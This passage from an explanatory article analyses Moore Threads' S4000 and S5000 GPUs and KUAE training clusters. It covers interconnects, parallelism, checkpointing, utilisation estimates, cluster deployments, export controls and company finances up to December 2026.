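| Maximum power | 450 W | 400 W |

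The S4000 has a higher FP32 peak than the A100, but training relies mostly on 16-bit arithmetic, where its peak is less than a third of the A100's. Its memory and link bandwidths are closer to 40% of the A100's, so they are fairly well matched to its arithmetic. Power efficiency is a bigger weakness, since the A100 can do about three and a half times as much BF16 arithmetic per watt. A cluster of 1,000 S4000s has the same peak 16-bit throughput as about 314 A100s.

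### How KUAE connects the cards

The first KUAE clusters are built from MCCX D800 servers. Moore Threads says each server has eight S4000s, two Intel Xeon processors and 1 TB of system memory. Intel would now need a US licence to sell those processors to Moore Threads. A 1,000-card cluster contains 125 of these servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor unveils cutting-edge new AI GPUs*.

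MTLink connects two, four or eight cards inside a server at up to 240 GB/s. Cards in different servers communicate over a network with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read and write another's memory without going through its CPU. EvoKernel lists 200 gigabits per second (25 GB/s) per card for this network. That is about a tenth of MTLink's peak, so the software has to keep the heaviest traffic inside the servers.

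Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself, its correction and the records used to size each adjustment. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1,120 GB, while one server's cards hold 384 GB. Three servers would have almost no room left for intermediate results, so four is a more realistic minimum.

Within each server, the eight cards can share the work by tensor parallelism, which splits every large matrix among them. Each card calculates part of a result, and the cards then combine the parts over MTLink. A typical model of this size has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, so a text of 4,096 tokens becomes a 67 MB block of 16-bit numbers. The cards must combine a block of this size about four times per layer, or about 320 times per text.

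The four servers can divide the layers by pipeline parallelism, with 20 consecutive layers each. A server passes the 67 MB block to the next one only after finishing its own layers, so the block crosses the slower network three times on the way forward and three times on the way back. But later servers sit idle until the first text reaches them. Splitting each batch of text into many small pieces shortens the wait.

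A cluster of 1,000 cards can hold 31 of these four-server groups, each with its own copy of the model. The copies train on different parts of the text, a method called data parallelism. After every step, each card averages about 4.4 GB of corrections with its counterparts in the other groups. This takes roughly a third of a second at 25 GB/s, while a step of four million tokens would take about a minute at the training speed Moore Threads gave for such a model. The company's communication library, MCCL, handles the exchanges.

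Moore Threads reports 91% linear scaling at 1,000 cards, meaning the cluster runs at 91% of the speed it would have if performance grew in proportion to the number of cards. The data-parallel traffic in this example is light enough to make that believable, although the company doesn't give the size of the smaller baseline system. Moore Threads spent 428 million yuan developing KUAE, more than half of what it spent on the S4000's chip.

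### Recovering from failures

One broken card can stop an entire training run because the other cards wait for its results. The training program therefore saves copies of the model and the training records, called checkpoints, and restarts from the latest one after a failure. With hourly checkpoints, each failure loses half an hour of work on average, plus the restart time.

KUAE saves checkpoints asynchronously, so training can continue while the system writes them to storage. Moore Threads claimed that saving a checkpoint takes under two minutes, according to TechPowerUp, but the time depends on the size of the model. A checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model takes up nearly 1 TB, so four servers would each have to write about 2 GB per second to save it in two minutes. The company's software can also restart a run automatically.

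Failures become much more frequent as a cluster grows. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia cards, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per card, a 1,000-card cluster would stop about once every two days and a 10,000-card cluster about once every five hours. With hourly checkpoints, the larger cluster would lose about a tenth of its time to repeated work.

### Training speed in practice

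At the launch, Moore Threads stated that a 1,000-card cluster could train the 70-billion-parameter version of Aquila2, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, in 33 days. TechPowerUp gives the amount of training data as 200 billion, presumably tokens. The usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens then gives the cluster's utilisation:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

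33 days = 2.85 × 10⁶ seconds

8.4 × 10²² ÷ (2.85 × 10⁶) ÷ 1,000 cards = 29.5 TFLOPS per card

29.5 ÷ 98 = 30% utilisation

The company also gave a training time of 56 days for a model with 130 billion parameters. With the same amount of data, that implies 33% utilisation, so the two estimates are roughly consistent. If the S4000's peak were 200 TFLOPS, utilisation on the 70-billion-parameter model would be only 15%.

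A cluster can have 91% scaling and 30% utilisation because scaling measures only the speed lost as the cluster grows. Utilisation also falls when cards lose time inside a single server, for example while they wait for data from memory.

Two hundred billion tokens is also little training data. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. At the speed Moore Threads stated, the 1,000-card cluster would need about 330 days to train a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens.

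The company reported better utilisation the following year. *Moore Threads Upgrades KUAE Intelligent Computing Center to Support AI Power* (Sun, 2024) gives a figure of 50% for the 1,000-card cluster in July 2024. If that figure uses the same definition and applies to a model of this size, the 33-day run would take about 20 days. The improvement could come from better software or from a smaller model that needs less communication.

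The table separates a training run that the company reported as finished from its launch estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | S4000 cards | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-infini-3B | 3 billion | – | 1,000 | 13.2 days | Reported as trained |
| Aquila2 | 70 billion | 200 billion | 1,000 | 33 days | Estimate |
| Unnamed model | 130 billion | 200 billion (assumed) | 1,000 | 56 days | Estimate |

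According to Klotz, in *China-made Moore Threads AI GPUs used for three billion parameter LLM training*, MT-infini-3B trained without interruption. That would be unusually reliable, since Meta's failure rate would imply about six interruptions over the same period. Moore Threads may not have counted failures from which the software recovered automatically. The run shows that the cluster could finish a real training job, but a 3-billion-parameter model is an easy test of its links because a single server can easily hold a full copy of the training state, which takes 48 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

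### From 1,000 cards to 10,000

In July 2024 Moore Threads presented a version of KUAE designed for 10,000 cards. Zhang Jianzhong, the company's founder, argued that AI developers needed larger clusters to keep up with the rapid release of new models, while most Chinese companies could obtain only a few thousand cards. The company aimed for 60% utilisation and more than 99% stability in the 10,000-card cluster.

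With S4000s, the design would have a peak of 0.98 exaFLOPS, about the same as 3,100 A100s. At 60% utilisation, it could train a 70-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens in under 17 days. Reaching that utilisation would be harder than at 1,000 cards, because there would be more groups to synchronise and more failures.

The plans had reached different stages:

| Project | Partners | Status in 2024 |
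|---|---|---|
| 1,000-card KUAE cluster | – | Running, and used to train MT-infini-3B |
| Three 10,000-card clusters | China Mobile Qinghai, China Unicom Qinghai, Beijing Dedaoxin, China Energy Engineering and Guilin Huajue | Announced, with strategic partnerships to build them |

A strategic partnership is weaker evidence than a purchase contract, and Sun reported no order sizes or opening dates for the three large clusters. Moore Threads' accounts suggest that it didn't deliver a complete 10,000-card cluster in 2024. Its revenue that year was 438 million yuan. Even if all of it had come from one such cluster, that would be less than 44,000 yuan (about US$6,000) per card, including the servers and network. The 10,000-card cluster that Moore Threads later put into service uses a newer card, the S5000.

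## The S5000 and clusters of ten thousand cards and more, 2025 and 2026

The MTT S5000, which uses the Pinghu chip, is Moore Threads' main card for training large models. *Moore Threads Delivers 20,000 GPUs for a Single AI Cluster* (Faisal, 2026) lists the company's specifications: up to 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, 80 GB of memory, 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 784 GB/s over MTLink. The S5000's memory is about twice as fast as the S4000's, and its links are more than three times as fast. Moore Threads' annual report (2026) describes the 1,000 TFLOPS as "dense", meaning the figure doesn't depend on skipping zeros, a method that doubles many advertised peaks.

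The S5000's BF16 rate is probably 500 TFLOPS, though the company's product page doesn't give one. Moore Threads' white paper on using the card to process prompts, *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026), estimates that an eight-card server can earn about 646,000 yuan a month, or 161,500 yuan per PFLOPS (1,000 TFLOPS). Dividing the first figure by the second gives 4 PFLOPS per server, or 500 TFLOPS per card. That is half the card's FP8 peak, the usual ratio between the two formats.

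The table compares the S5000 with four Nvidia cards, using dense peaks.

| | S5000 | A100 80 GB | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (TFLOPS) | about 500 (inferred) | 312 | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| FP8 (TFLOPS) | 1,000 | – | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Link between cards (GB/s) | 784 | 600 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
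| US limits on sales to China | Not applicable | Restricted since 2022 | Restricted since October 2023 | Licence needed since April 2025 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The S5000 has about half the arithmetic speed and half the memory bandwidth of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Its links are almost twice as fast as the H800's, which Nvidia slowed to comply with US rules. Compared with the H20, which Nvidia designed after the US restricted the H800, the S5000 has more than three times the peak BF16 speed but only 40% of the memory bandwidth.

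The S5000's faster arithmetic should make it much better than the H20 for training. The H20 is better at generating text, because a GPU must read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. The white paper proposes a similar split, with S5000s processing long prompts and a CUDA GPU with high memory bandwidth generating the answers.

### What FP8 changes in training

An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so a program training in FP8 usually multiplies each block of numbers by a scale factor to fit them into the format's narrow range, multiplies the matrices in FP8, and adds up the products in a more precise format. It also keeps the main copy of the parameters in higher precision, because FP8 would round away most of the small corrections to them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model this way in 2024 on Nvidia H800s.

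FP8 doubles the S5000's peak computing speed and halves the memory traffic for the numbers it covers. The gain for a whole training run is smaller. On its product page, *MTT S5000*, Moore Threads claims more than 30%. If FP8 halves the time spent on matrix multiplication, a 30% gain in speed means that matrix multiplication previously took about 46% of the run. The rest goes to work that FP8 speeds up little or not at all, such as updating the parameters and exchanging data among cards.

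### Results from 10,000 cards

At its developer conference in December 2025, Moore Threads published its first training results for a 10,000-card cluster. *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance* (Xu, 2025) identified the system as KUAE 2.0 and reported 60% utilisation on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 40% on mixture-of-experts models. Effective training time exceeded 90%, and scaling efficiency was close to 95%.

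The product page gives the 60% for Llama 3 70B and the 40% for a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, presumably DeepSeek-V2. It doesn't give the number format, batch size or test length. The format matters because 60% would be 600 TFLOPS per card if measured against the FP8 peak, but 300 against the probable BF16 peak.

The lower figure fits the company's other claims much better. Moore Threads says the S5000 reaches more than 74% of the training performance of a "leading international flagship". Only one of the three reference cards in the page's footnote has a higher peak than the S5000, and its specifications are those of the H100. Meta reported 38–43% utilisation when it trained Llama 3 on H100s, or roughly 400 TFLOPS per card. An S5000 running at 300 TFLOPS would reach about 75% of that. At 600 TFLOPS it would be faster than the H100, and 74% would be an oddly low figure to claim.

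Effective training time normally means the share of a run left after failures, restarts and repeated work. At Meta's failure rate, a 10,000-card cluster that saved checkpoints hourly would lose about a tenth of its time to repeated work alone, so staying above 90% requires more frequent saving or fewer failures. Moore Threads says its system finds and replaces failed cards, slow cards and cards that silently produce wrong results. Meta also reported more than 90% for Llama 3, so Moore Threads' figure is plausible, but its goal for a 10,000-card cluster in 2024 was 99% stability.

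### Why mixture-of-experts models run less efficiently

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V2 picks six of 160 experts for each token and has two more that process every token. The model uses about 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token.

The experts are on different cards, so in every layer the cards send tokens to them and collect the results. DeepSeek-V2 represents a token with 5,120 numbers, or about 10 KB in a 16-bit format. Sending it to six cards and getting six results back moves about 123 KB, which takes 2.5 microseconds at 50 GB/s, the speed of a 400-gigabit network port. At 500 TFLOPS, a card needs about 1.4 microseconds for the layer's forward calculation. DeepSeek reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts on three cards. A good training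 program also sends data while it calculates, but the cards usually still spend some time waiting.

The calculation itself is also less efficient. Each expert receives only about 4% of the tokens, so the card uses each parameter it loads for fewer multiplications. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so cards with less work have to wait for the busiest card.

Faster links across more cards would help with the communication. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Moore Threads showed the MTT C256, which fits 256 GPUs into two standard racks. According to TechNode (2026), every card can reach every other through a single network layer, with a delay of under a microsecond. In an ordinary S5000 server, MTLink connects only eight cards, and traffic to experts outside that group uses the slower network. With 256 connected cards, the whole exchange could stay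 on the fast links. Moore Threads hasn't shown how much this raises the 40%.

### The 236-billion-parameter model

At the same event, Moore Threads demonstrated training a 236-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on more than 25 trillion tokens. According to 金融界's summary of the company's half-year report, *同比增长147%！摩尔线程上半年营收17.36亿元超去年全年，国产GPU商业化迎来“关键一跃”* (2026), a partner had trained a model of this size, very probably the same one, from scratch to completion on an S5000 cluster. The summary doesn't name the partner, and neither account gives the number of cards, the active parameters or benchmark scores.

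The size matches DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. If the new model also has 21 billion active parameters, its training took about this much arithmetic:

6 × (21 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10¹²) = 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is close to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open models at the end of 2024. At 40% of the probable BF16 peak, 10,000 S5000s would need about 18 days, and 1,000 cards about six months. A finished run of this size would be far stronger evidence than MT-infini-3B, the small model Moore Threads trained on S4000s. Without benchmark scores, though, outsiders can't tell whether the resulting model is good.

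Moore Threads has published one check on training quality. While training the DeepSeek model on 10,000 cards, it compared the loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of a cluster of leading foreign GPUs. The two differed by 0.6% over the first 30,000 steps, and the model trained on the S5000 scored higher on later tests after the same amount of data. This makes a serious fault in the arithmetic unlikely, but problems with numerical precision can appear later in a run. If each step used 38 million tokens, as DeepSeek-V2's did for most of its training, 30,000 steps would cover only about 1.1 trillion tokens.

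Less detail is available about other models trained on the card. 金融界 reported that a 10,000-card KUAE cluster had completed a validation run for a scientific foundation model. Moore Threads also supplies computing power to university projects, including a robotics world model at Peking University, and has an agreement with the self-driving company Pony.ai. These arrangements show interest in the hardware but don't show that it has produced finished models. For MusaCoder, the company only trained existing Alibaba models further.

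### Clusters in service, delivered and planned

| Cluster | Cards | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KUAE cluster in the annual report | 10,000 | In service by April 2026 |
| Clusters in Beijing, Hangzhou and Wuxi | 10,000 each | Running, according to Faisal |
| KUAE order of March 2026 | 10,000 | Ordered; opening date not public |
| Cluster for an unnamed customer | 20,000 | Delivered and powered on |
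| JD Cloud cluster | 100,000 | Planned |

Some of these entries may overlap, since the annual report doesn't give the location of its cluster. Zhang Jianzhong said at a September earnings briefing that Moore Threads was one of the few suppliers with 10,000-card training clusters in commercial use on a single network, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程：MTT S系列智算卡支撑训练、推理及科学计算的算力需求* (2026).

The March order was worth 660 million yuan, according to TrendForce (2026). If the order covers all 10,000 cards, each card costs 66,000 yuan (about US$9,800), including its share of the servers and network. That price is low for hardware of this class, so the order may cover only part of a system.

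Moore Threads announced the 20,000-card delivery, its largest for a single cluster, on 6 December 2026. The customer had installed and switched on all the cards and planned to use them mainly to train large models, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程：面向大模型训练的2万卡全功能GPU产品已全部交付* (2026). Moore Threads supplied only the GPUs, while the customer led the construction and ordered through server makers and distributors, as 封面新闻's *2万张S5000交付 国产GPU万卡级规模落地AI训练* (2026) reported. The company described the installation as one stage of the project and warned that further orders were uncertain. Neither the customer's name nor the price is public.

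JD Cloud, the cloud business of the retailer JD, announced its plan with Moore Threads in September. It wants to use the cluster for JD's JoyAI models and rent capacity to other companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). The article gives no price, completion date or card model.

### How long a large run would take

A training run of 10²⁵ operations is about three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The EU's AI Act uses the same number as the threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An optimistic estimate for the new cluster assumes 40% of the FP8 peak on all 20,000 cards:

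20,000 × (1,000 × 10¹²) × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 14.5 days

The real time would almost certainly be longer, mainly because the published 40% probably refers to the BF16 peak. In that case each card delivers 200 TFLOPS in BF16, and the run takes 29 days. The 30% gain that Moore Threads claims for FP8 would raise the rate to 260 TFLOPS and shorten the run to about 22 days. If 90% of the total time is effective training, the FP8 run takes about 25 days.

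Doubling the cluster from 10,000 to 20,000 cards would also increase the waiting and the failures. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of 20,000 cards would stop every two and a half hours, so its operators would have to save checkpoints much more often than once an hour. A developer also needs time for test runs before the main training run and further training after it.

### Demand and revenue

The US restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in 2022 and of the H800 in 2023. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then allowed some sales again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department began to review applications case by case the following month, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. In December 2026, Faisal reported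 that China's access to Nvidia's most advanced chips was still restricted and that Nvidia hardware was selling at high prices on the grey market.

Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 in 2025. In September 2026, the industry ministry called for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 cards and for more work to adapt infrastructure to Chinese chips. TrendForce (2026) expected domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market that year. Moore Threads would therefore have a protected market even if the US relaxed its export rules further.

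The company's listing gave it money to expand. It raised about 8 billion yuan by selling 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan each when it joined Shanghai's STAR Market on 5 December 2025 (魏, 2026, *摩尔线程中报增收减亏，A股上市8个月后启动赴港上市*). Eight months later it announced plans for a second listing in Hong Kong.

Revenue reached 1.736 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and 3.289 billion in the first nine months, four times as much as a year earlier. The third quarter alone brought in 1.553 billion yuan, more than all of 2025, and was profitable. The first half had ended with a net loss of 11.6 million yuan, or 151 million excluding subsidies, investment gains and other one-off items.

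Cash is a bigger concern. Operations used 2.17 billion yuan in the first half, mostly because Moore Threads bought supplies in advance. Its inventory rose from 1.33 billion yuan to 3.55 billion in six months. This inventory could become revenue quickly if large orders continue, but it would lose value if customers waited for a newer chip. Rising costs, which the company blames on more expensive raw materials, help explain the fall in its gross margin.

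### Huawei and Cambricon

Moore Threads is growing fast but remains much smaller than Cambricon, which had first-half revenue of 5.996 billion yuan and a net profit of 2.311 billion, according to Global Times. It is one of the largest of the newer GPU companies, with first-quarter revenue of 738 million yuan, compared with 562 million at MetaX, which listed in Shanghai the same month as Moore Threads.

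Huawei doesn't publish separate sales figures for its Ascend AI chips, but it has explained its training methods in far more detail than Moore Threads has. Its paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. Moore Threads' 40% is higher, but the models and chips differ.

The C256 also has competition. Leitech (2026) described large multi-chip systems from Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin and others at the same conference in July. A partner of Moore Threads told Xu in late 2025 that Chinese GPUs were still one or two generations behind the world's best in performance and software, but were already good value for running trained models in many applications.

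### The Huagang chips

Moore Threads announced its next architecture, Huagang, in December 2025, along with two chips, Huashan for AI and Lushan for graphics. The company claimed 50% higher compute density and ten times the energy efficiency, but didn't give full test conditions. According to TechNode, Huagang also adds FP4, a 4-bit format that can speed up AI, and supports clusters of up to 100,000 GPUs.

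TMTPost's *China’s Moore Threads Courts Developers as it Takes Aim at Nvidia* reported that the company planned to start mass production of its new AI and graphics chips in 2026. Both were still in development at the end of June. By then, Moore Threads had spent about 22% of the money it had set aside for each chip from its listing, though it may have paid for some of the work from other funds.

Lushan is closer to release. In September the company said it would launch the chip at the end of 2026 and announce a sales date later, according to IT之家's *摩尔线程“庐山”GPU首发国产硬件光追，预计年底推出* (2026). TechSpot's *Moore Threads teases gaming GPU with up to 64GB of VRAM* (2026) says the launch is expected at the company's conference on 29 and 30 December. Moore Threads claims Lushan runs big-budget games up to 15 times as fast as the S80, but reviewers found that card very slow.

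On 1 December Zhang said he expected a Huagang GPU before the end of the year, according to 东方财富网's *摩尔线程张建中：预计年内推出基于“花港”架构的全功能GPU产品* (2026). He was probably referring to Lushan, the graphics chip at the centre of the company's year-end launch plans. Huashan matters more for training, especially for a 100,000-card cluster like JD Cloud's.
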